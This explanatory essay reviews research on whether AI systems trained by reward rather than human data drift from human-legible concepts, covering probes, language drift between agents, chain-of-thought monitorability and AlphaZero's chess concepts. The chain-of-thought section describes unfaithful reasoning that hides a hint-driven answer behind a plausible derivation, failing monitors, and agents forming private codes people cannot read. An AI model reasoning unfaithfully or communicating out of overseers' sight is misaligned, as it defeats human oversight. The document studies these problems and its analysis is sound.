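# Do AI systems trained without human data lose human-legible concepts?

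## What human-legible means and how drift is measured

Most AI systems learn partly by imitating human data, which are records of what people did or wrote, such as games, demonstrations and text. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, used no human data. It started with random settings and reached superhuman strength through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Reasoning language models first learn to imitate huge amounts of human text, and their developers then train them on problems where only a right final answer earns a reward. In both cases, the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow how the system reached its result. The question is whether such training therefore makes AI systems harder for people to understand and oversee.

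Both systems are trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. RL adjusts a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that gives a probability to each possible action or next word. In a chess position, for example, a policy might give 0.6 to a knight move and 0.1 to a pawn push. If games with the pawn push keep ending in wins, training raises that move's probability.

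A language model's actions are words. A reasoning model writes text called a chain of thought before its answer. Given 17 × 6 − 2, it might write "17 × 6 is 102, take away 2" and then answer 100. RL on checkable answers rewards the correct answer, 100, but doesn't score the working. Many tasks have no checkable answer, so developers often use a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score outputs. For example, people might pick the better summary in each of many thousands of pairs, and the network learns to predict their picks.

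An AI system can drift away from people in what it represents internally, what it writes, and how it behaves. Each needs its own measure, because a system can drift in one without drifting in the others. For example, two language agents can exchange good English sentences but attach private meanings to them. AlphaZero writes nothing, so researchers can study only its internal activity and its moves.

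### Inside the network: concepts and probes

In this research, a concept is a feature of a situation that people name and use, written as a function from inputs to values. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the bishop pair as a simple example. The function returns 1 if the side to play has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as the mobility of one side's pieces, take a range of values.

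To find out whether a network carries a concept, researchers freeze it, run many positions through it and record the activations z at some layer. They then fit a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of those activations, w·z + b, and test it on positions held back from the fitting. For concepts with a range of values, McGrath and colleagues score the probe by

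r² = 1 − Σ(true value − predicted value)² / Σ(true value − mean value)²

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. If three positions have true values 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors sum to 0.5 and the squared differences between the true values and their average sum to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

The probe has to be simple because a flexible one can learn the concept or memorise the examples, and its score then reflects the probe more than the network. Controls help with this problem. McGrath and colleagues, who recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers. Language researchers often shuffle the labels and subtract the accuracy on the shuffled task from the accuracy on the real one, a control described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*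 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in the activations, not that the network uses it. Researchers fit the probe after the network has been trained, and the fitting doesn't take into account what the network outputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. The activations may carry information that later layers ignore, or the probe may depend on some other feature that usually accompanies the concept. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model had given the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

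Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Amnesic probing deletes the part of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and then checks whether the outputs change. Results vary. Belinkov reviews work by Elazar and colleagues, who found that removing an easily probed grammatical property from a language model could make little difference to its outputs. In an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, adjusting the activations improved a language model's subject–verb agreement. Unchanged outputs don't prove that the network doesn't use the information since, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may hold the same information elsewhere.

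Probes are also a limited measure of drift because they test only for concepts that researchers have defined. A network could have learned every concept in the chess manuals and a hundred more that no manual contains, and it would still score perfectly on the probes. A low score is ambiguous too, because the concept may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

### Outward language

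Language drift occurs when a trained agent's language moves away from human form, meaning or use. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studies it in a game where a speaker sees two images and sends a message about one, and a listener has to pick the right image. The paper distinguishes drift in structure, meaning and use.

Structural drift is loss of grammar and fluency. It is measured by the log probability of a message under a language model trained on human text. A speaker trained only on human captions scored −8.63. After further training on reward alone, its score fell to −442.00, and it produced messages that began "it is camping camping". Semantic drift occurs when words stop matching the picture. For example, one speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground. To measure semantic drift, the researchers used a model that also takes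 the image as input, and they counted the words each message shared with human captions.

Pragmatic drift is harder to catch. One speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when the sentence was true of both images. A human listener could only guess, but the machine listener chose correctly because the pair had attached an extra meaning to the sentence during training. The measure of this drift is the gap between the speaker's success with the machine listener and its success with people. In one test, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target image. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the machine listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward also altered both agents' vision networks, the machine listener succeeded 96% of the time and people 88%, which showed that the agents had begun to form a private code even though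 every message was fluent, accurate English.

This is a reason to prefer a reader's success over similarity to human text when both measures are available. Similarity is easier to measure, and much of the literature uses it. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) lists negative log-likelihood and BLEU, a score for overlap with reference sentences, among the usual measures. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that a constraint towards "Englishness" reduced drift somewhat but did not ensure that meaning was preserved.

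Another common measure is the distance between a trained policy and the model of human text it started from. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the starting model Q gives "sofa" a probability of 0.9 and "couch" 0.1, and the trained policy P gives each 0.5. Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

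D(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and otherwise it generally depends on their order. The order matters most when one distribution gives zero probability to a word the other uses. If the trained policy drops "couch" altogether, D(P‖Q) is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, while D(Q‖P) is infinite. Developers who subtract a KL penalty from the reward usually put the trained policy first. With that order, the penalty is small when a rare human word disappears and large when the policy favours words the starting model almost never produced. In either order, KL measures the change in wording, whether or not readers now find it harder to follow.

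### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is one of three properties of a chain of thought that need separate evidence. A chain of thought is legible if a human reader or an independent model can understand it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow and in the user's language. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a confused or mistaken argument can score 4.

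Text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. If a prompt includes a professor's preference for option B, and the model picks B for that reason but writes out a clear derivation from physics, the derivation is legible but unfaithful. Text is monitorable if it lets an overseer predict or detect the behaviour that matters, so whether text is monitorable depends on the overseer. A chain of thought that contains a plan to deceive the user is monitorable for anyone who can read it.

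Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that evidence for one of these properties may not be evidence for the other. They gave three language-model judges some computer code, a model's security analysis of it, and the correct answer. On one model's analyses, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, when labelling everything "correct" would have scored 53%. The judges unanimously passed one analysis that rested on an impossible bug. Despite the judges' failure, there was modest evidence that the reasoning had some tie to the model's computation. Deleting an internal direction linked to spotting vulnerabilities changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions. In a second task, with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly detected which answers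 had changed, but a rule that used only the final answers did equally well. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning was faithful, or even that it helped the monitor.

### Behaviour

The measure for behaviour is success with human partners on a cooperative task. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why the task must be cooperative. In its competitive example, a program's plan would earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it earns 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative example, the plan would earn 8 points if the human acted as predicted, but it earns 1 because the human does something else. Misreading people does not hurt the program's score in the competitive game, so beating human champions is no evidence that people can read a program's play.

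Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks work in the same kitchen for a shared score. They compared the score an agent gets when paired with a copy of itself to the score it gets when paired with a person. They also cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, where agents trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess immediately.

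### Three training regimes

A system can be trained without human data, as AlphaZero was, with human data first and reward afterwards, or with human data throughout, so that it keeps imitating people while it learns from reward. Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers in all three ways in their image game, which makes the comparison unusually direct. The table shows success on the harder image pairs, where guessing scores 0.50.

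| Speaker's training | Machine listener trained alongside | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human language | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Human captions only, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions first, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions first, then reward with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward together, low weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Captions and reward together, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.69 |
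| Captions first, then reward only for choosing among sampled captions | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The speaker trained without human language communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but its messages were useless to people. (Its vision came from a pretrained network, so only its language was learned without human data.) Training with reward after captions lowered the speaker's score with human listeners by 16 percentage points, and adding the KL penalty recovered 7 of them. For the last row, the researchers froze the captioning model and used reward to train a separate component that picked one of the model's 20 sampled captions. People understood that speaker better than the one trained on captions alone.

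Most language models in these studies are trained on human data first and with reward afterwards. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, call this the standard pipeline for goal-driven dialogue agents, and Brandizzi describes language drift as arising when supervised language learning is combined with RL. Reasoning models are also trained in this order, even if people speak of them as learning without human examples. These cases test what happens when the pressure to imitate people weakens or stops, but not what develops where that pressure never existed. A model that starts with human vocabulary and grammar may keep much of both for a long time simply because nothing in its later training changes them.

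### Three claims about drift

Arguments about drift can mix claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that drift can happen. One clear case is enough to establish this, such as the speaker that human listeners could not understand.

A stronger claim is that drift happens predictably. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* makes this claim about any agent optimised for a reward that has nothing to do with language. The frozen captioner does not fit the claim easily, because reward improved human understanding there. To support the claim, drift would have to recur across tasks, and missing human data would have to be the cause. The cause could instead be some other feature of training. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) attributes the poor teamwork of self-play agents to the fact that they only had to coordinate with themselves, and addresses it by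 using a wider range of artificial partners, still without human data.

The strongest claim is that nobody can prevent drift without a loss of performance. It is the hardest to establish, because a single remedy that preserves performance would refute it for that task. It is also unclear until someone specifies whether performance means success with the training partner or with people. With its machine listener, the speaker that chose among captions scored 0.83, while the speaker that learned from reward alone scored 0.98. With people, the caption-choosing speaker scored 0.86 and the reward-only speaker scored 0.50. The result therefore supports the claim under the first definition and contradicts it under the second.

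## Reasons to expect drift and reasons to expect shared concepts

### Reward without any pressure to stay legible

The simplest argument for drift is that a reward for results does nothing to keep a system legible. Suppose a speaker and a listener share ten words and earn a reward whenever the listener picks the right object. If both swap the meanings of "red" and "blue", they earn as much as before. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match ten words to ten meanings, and all of them earn the same reward, but only one matches English. A pair that starts from random settings will almost certainly settle on a code that people can't read, as the speaker trained only on reward did in Lazaridou and colleagues' image game.

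The argument is weaker for a system that starts with human language, because something in training would have to move it away from that language. A penalty on length could do this, since a private abbreviation would get a higher reward than a full sentence. Drift could also be a side effect of training for better answers. The same weights produce both the wording and the answer, so an update that improves the answer may change the wording.

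The argument also applies less directly to a network's internal concepts. Training a network to imitate human text directly shapes the words it produces, but does not directly require its activations to be readable. Removing human data therefore removes a direct pressure on language but only an indirect one on internal concepts.

If the argument is right, text should become harder to follow as training on results continues, especially where illegible text gets more reward. The argument would be wrong if long training of this kind, across many tasks, left the text as easy to follow as at the start.

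### Concepts better than human ones

A stronger system may also benefit from abandoning human concepts. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and they share what they know in speech, one word at a time. The bishop pair suits these limits because a chess player can check it at a glance and name it in two words. A network can weigh hundreds of features at once. If some unnamed combination of them predicts the winner better than "king safety" does, training that rewards winning will favour that combination.

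Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect large gains from moving beyond human data. Both are leading RL researchers, and Silver worked on AlphaZero. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to exceed them in important fields, and that human judges cannot reward a strategy whose value they fail to see. They want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions instead, as a health assistant could from its user's heart rate and sleep. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. They say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

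They also think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones. Imitation can also pass on mistakes. They suggest that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits.

Silver and Sutton concede in a single sentence that future systems may be harder to interpret once they move away from human data and human ways of thinking. They add that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They weigh these risks against some safety benefits. For example, an agent could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change course, and people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step. But these benefits depend partly on people noticing that something is wrong, which is harder with a system they can't interpret.

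The history of science also suggests that people can understand better concepts once they are discovered. Quantum mechanics replaced earlier ideas, and students learn it every year. The argument for drift must therefore also claim that people could not learn a system's new concepts, or could not learn them fast enough to oversee it. If that is true, human concepts should explain less and less of a system's decisions as it surpasses human strength. The argument would fail if human concepts still explained the decisions of systems far stronger than any person.

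### Natural abstractions

The opposing view is that many concepts come from the world and not from the people who use them. Someone about to drink a cup of tea needs to know how hot and how full it is, but the positions of its individual molecules make no difference to anyone across the table.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". He notes that people can usually choose the chunks so that the summaries are short, and he argues that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work the way it does. His natural abstraction hypothesis adds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of cognitive systems arrive at approximately the same ones. If the hypothesis is right, a system could acquire the concept of temperature without human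 data.

In chess, "far away" could mean the end of the game. An exposed king can still matter twenty moves later, so any system that predicts results has a use for the concept. But a summary's usefulness also depends on how much the learner can compute. Many chess rules of thumb replace calculations that people can't do, and a system that can do those calculations may not need the rules. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for concepts that describe the world than for human shortcuts.

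The most detailed critique, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, which is based on redundant information. It gives formal proofs of several of his results but criticises his research agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Theorems about which summaries exist do not show that training will find them, so the hypothesis needs to be tested by experiment.

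The hypothesis implies that strong systems trained separately in the same environment should develop the same concepts, including many human ones. AlphaZero is a natural test because it played chess by the same rules as humans but did not train on their games. If equally strong systems relied on unrelated features, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

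*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the paper compares photographs and captions to those shadows.

Huh and colleagues expect representations to converge because fewer of them work for many tasks than for a few. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, which keeps large ones from learning needlessly complicated ones.

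They derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. In the idealised world, the best such network gives two observations a and b a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln( P(a | b) / P(a) )

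If umbrellas appear in 10% of all scenes but in 40% of those close to rain, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of umbrellas and rain is ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39. The figure is the same whether a camera records the scenes or a writer describes them, so a vision network and a language network should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one; no photograph fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. But they found that the patterns in which colours occur together in images, and colour words in text, both roughly reproduce how people perceive colours.

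To compare real networks, they list each item's k nearest neighbours in both and measure the overlap:

score = (1/n) Σ (number of neighbours on both lists for item i) / k

If the comparison uses each item's 10 nearest neighbours, and two of a photograph's neighbours in the vision network are also its caption's neighbours in the language model, that item scores 0.2. Better language models scored higher with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

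Later work narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks inflate some similarity measures even when the data are unrelated, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only similarity above a high threshold set by the shuffled scores. The correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall geometry and the strength of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

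Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the convergence extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, the researchers connected all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length. More capable networks generally had more of these links in common, but the trend flattened when the lengths also had to match closely.

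Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical. With k fixed at 10, the alignment score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they enlarged the set of candidate neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million. In a small set, a car's neighbours may be other cars because nothing closer is available. In a large set, its nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model may be captions about the same make. They also found that alignment rose as language models got stronger, but that this trend levelled off for recent models.

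*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because matching the ten nearest neighbours is harder in a larger set. Koepke and colleagues accept that the test becomes finer, and their score held steady when they increased the number of neighbours with the size of the set. But scores for pairs of models with the same kind of input held steady even under the finer test, so its difficulty alone does not explain the drop. The evidence better supports the conclusion that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

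Shared concepts may not be enough for oversight. An overseer can know that a network represents a car without knowing what the network will do about it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) cites a proof by Braun and colleagues that similarity in representation can be entirely independent of similarity in function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

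A more basic problem with this evidence is that most of the networks learned from human data. People wrote the text and chose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to design systems that mimic human reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, came closer to a test without human examples. They trained networks to predict what happens next in simulated environments, such as a maze, and gave each one input from a different frozen vision model. Early in training, the networks' internal states usually resembled each other less than their inputs did. By the tenth pass through the data, the resemblance had often grown again, which suggests that the shared task made them more alike.

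The network whose input came from ResNet, an older type of vision model, remained different from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the network also planned worst in four of the five environments, so its poor performance could be part of the explanation. Since the frozen vision models had been trained on photographs, human choices still shaped the networks' input.

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts little about AlphaZero. Huh and colleagues limit it to systems that do well at many tasks, and expect specialised systems to find shortcuts that may have little to do with reality. For general systems, it implies that representations should keep growing more similar as capability increases. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the prediction to people. If brains share the same representation, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain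 recordings better. A lasting plateau in either trend would count against the hypothesis, and the levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues report may be an early sign of one.

### Variety in training

Human data may matter less than the variety of situations a system meets. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and saws. The agent had no human games to imitate, and the coin was its only source of reward. It still developed internal features that responded to coins, enemies and saws. When the researchers edited the network to ignore its saw feature, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed, so the agent was using the feature. Making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, which suggests that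 the agent did not rely on that feature alone.

Hilton and colleagues suspected that *CoinRun*'s randomly generated levels affected whether the network developed interpretable features. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops such features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training varies enough at that level. Without variety, a network can memorise instead of learning features that work in new situations. Variety is not always enough, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. In *CoinRun*, only the arrangement of objects varied, and the researchers found clear features only for objects. Features for simple visual patterns and for the game's overall dynamics remained hard to interpret.

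To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows the averages.

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
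| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level lasted.

The overall trend is large, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear to them. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, the experiment shows that a system can develop interpretable features without human examples, at least in a game whose objects people designed to be recognisable.

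If variety in training matters most, self-play that produces many kinds of position should lead to clearer concepts than imitating a narrow set of human games. The hypothesis would be wrong if varied training often left relevant features unreadable, or if narrow training often produced clear ones.

### Capability

Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, has conjectured that how interpretable a model is depends mainly on its capability. Evan Hubinger (2019) describes this idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the account is his own interpretation. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient shows how much one input counts. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. Interpretability rises again as models become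 able to express the full concepts. Olah expects it to fall again around human level, as models start to use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

His evidence for the rise is that stronger image networks tend to have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for instance, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. These networks learned from photographs that people had labelled, so the comparison does not show that the rise would occur without human data. The final fall was speculation. Hubinger suggests that it might not happen with an "amplified" overseer, whose abilities grow along with the models, instead of an unaided person.

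"Human level" is also hard to place on a single scale, since a system can be superhuman at chess and unable to do anything else. Within one task, however, the conjecture can be tested. If it is right, human concepts should become easier to find as a network approaches the strength of the best players, and harder after it passes them. If they kept getting easier to find well beyond that point, the last part of the conjecture would be wrong.

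## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is an unusually good test of whether a system can acquire human concepts without human data, because people have been naming chess concepts for centuries. Its neural network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It outputs a probability for each possible move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that predicts the result of the game. The network has 20 layers between input and output, each with 16,384 activations. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations and adds to them.

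During self-play, the network guides a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, focusing on moves that the network rates highly or that lead to promising positions. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's move probabilities and the game's result. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for the network to learn from. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, this loop ran for a million training steps, and nothing in it rewarded human-like play.

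### How the study looked for concepts

McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, needed concepts that a computer could calculate for thousands of positions. They took 93 functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by combining handwritten terms. These terms include material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety, often with separate versions for different phases of the game. The team wrote another 116 functions, including one that checks whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

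The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. These games served only to test the network and played no part in its training. For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. If c is a concept's true value and z is the list of activations, the probe for a concept with a range of values minimises

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

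The second part is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. This makes the probe sparse, meaning it can use only a small part of a layer's activations.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The resulting grids show when each concept becomes readable and in which layers. Layer 0, the raw board, and step 0, an untrained network, serve as controls. A probe can read the number of pieces a player has from any layer, including layer 0, so a high score for that concept is not evidence of what AlphaZero learned. As a further control, probes for random targets scored zero everywhere.

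For concepts with a range of values, the score is r². An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's squared error is a quarter of the squared error from always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 2 × (fraction correct) − 1, so random guessing scores 0, and 80% accuracy scores 0.6. McGrath and colleagues say that no single value separates present concepts from absent ones.

The score also measures how accessible information is, not whether it is present. The board already determines the value of every concept, so a rise in r² between the raw board and layer 10 shows that the network has put the information into a form from which a weighted sum can estimate that value more accurately.

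### What the probes found

Stockfish's total score combines all the engine's terms into one rating of the position. Probes could barely predict it early in training, but from 64,000 steps onwards they predicted it after 10 layers with an r² above 0.75. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. Accuracy usually increased over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. When the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, they found very similar patterns.

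McGrath and colleagues tried to predict v, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, from these concepts alone, using v ≈ tanh(w·c + b), where c is now a list of concept values. When the list contained only the difference between the two players' counts of each piece, the fitted weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine. With Stockfish's broader terms, material gained weight early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

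Kramnik reached a similar account by studying the games before he saw the other results. The 16,000-step version evaluated piece exchanges poorly and lost all 100 games against the 32,000-step version. Later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

Some of the probes' errors also had a chess explanation. The researchers examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was least accurate. In all 12 of these positions where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges, so its evaluation of a single position doesn't have to anticipate them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, which may be why its network learned to allow for the capture.

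The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts these results, although some of the concepts are a weak test of it. Any strong player has to notice a check or a threat of checkmate, because the rules make them decisive. King safety and mobility are more informative because they are judgements people developed through experience. Even these may favour a positive result, since engine programmers have good reason to keep terms that help win games. The study therefore shows that self-play can produce many useful human concepts, but it provides less evidence about concepts that people use mainly because they cannot calculate far ahead.

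### Two routes through the openings

AlphaZero's behaviour followed a different path from human history. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of its first moves by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each move. An untrained network gives the 20 possible first moves about equal probability, so H is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, H fell to an average of 2.86 bits. In human games, H rose over time. It was 0.33 bits for the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, because most began with the king's pawn moving two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it was 1.87 bits for top players.

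The comparison between AlphaZero's opening history and the human one is loose because AlphaZero's record includes its time as a complete beginner, while the human record mostly covers fairly skilled players. AlphaZero's training games also included deliberate randomness, which kept some probability on every move. Still, AlphaZero arrived at many standard openings. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability it assigned to four popular replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%.

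Separate training runs could also settle on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. One moves a pawn to a6, and the other, the Berlin defence, moves a knight to f6. The table shows the probability that each of four fully trained networks gave to these two moves.

| Training run | Pawn to a6 | Berlin defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
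| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

If the two replies are equally good, training the network to win doesn't favor either, and small accidents early in training can determine which one it plays. Chance can also determine which words two agents use when they invent a language, if any word would work equally well. The networks compared in the probing study had very similar concepts, so similar concepts do not guarantee similar moves.

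### Concepts that fade in later layers

The probe results also suggest some departure from human concepts. In well-trained networks, the scores for three of Stockfish's terms (threats, material and imbalance) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Imbalance compares the mix of pieces on each side and rewards the bishop pair, for example. By the last layer, the probes could not recover it at all. Over training, the score for threats rose as AlphaZero became stronger, then fell as it improved further.

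Other concepts were never easy to read. The number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop scored low even at its peak, and a few others stayed close to zero in every layer. Most low-scoring concepts involved pawns.

McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, without starting from human concepts. Some were easy to interpret, such as a pattern in layer 3 that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in later layers remain unexplained. Scores for human concepts also level off or fall after the early layers, so the study explains the first half of the network much better than the second. The later layers may be used to choose moves, or they may contain concepts that people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches for such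 concepts.

One explanation for the late decline is that the network discards information after using it. It may need to identify threats before it can compare moves, but not need the list of threats afterward. A concept could then influence the move and still be missing from the last layer. This is plausible for threats, but less clearly so for imbalance, which had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues measured only correlations. Removing a concept from the early layers and checking whether the move changed would test the explanation directly.

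The network may also encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. For example, a concept might be true when exactly one of two activations is on. No weighted sum of the two activations can separate those cases from the rest, but a slightly more complex rule can. McGrath and colleagues leave this possibility open.

There is better evidence that AlphaZero values some things differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's material term, which adjusts the value of pieces to the position, became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. But a simpler measure, which compares the two sides using a fixed value for each piece, became easier to read with depth. The later layers therefore still carried the material balance, but not Stockfish's version of it. Similarly, probes could accurately read specific facts about threats, such as whether a player could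 capture the queen, but did worse on Stockfish's overall threat score. Such differences need not make a system alien, since grandmasters also evaluate some positions differently from Stockfish.

Some low scores could be caused by the sparsity of the probes. A probe that can use only a few activations may miss a concept that depends on pieces all over the board. This would explain why pawn concepts did badly, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other piece. It explains the late decline less convincingly, because equally sparse probes worked in earlier layers, so the later layers would have to spread the same information over more activations.

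Different valuation best explains the results for material, and sparsity plausibly explains those for pawns. The evidence does not settle why threats and imbalance fade.

### A similar decline without self-play

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a broader decline in a different network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, using positions labelled by experts. Their probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but mostly only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would score about 50%. They conclude that the representations useful for winning diverge from those that match human thinking.

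Self-play cannot be the cause, because the network was not trained that way. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*) took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and used a later engine, Stockfish 16, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained the transformer to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. Even the estimates had a partly human origin, because Stockfish 16's network had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

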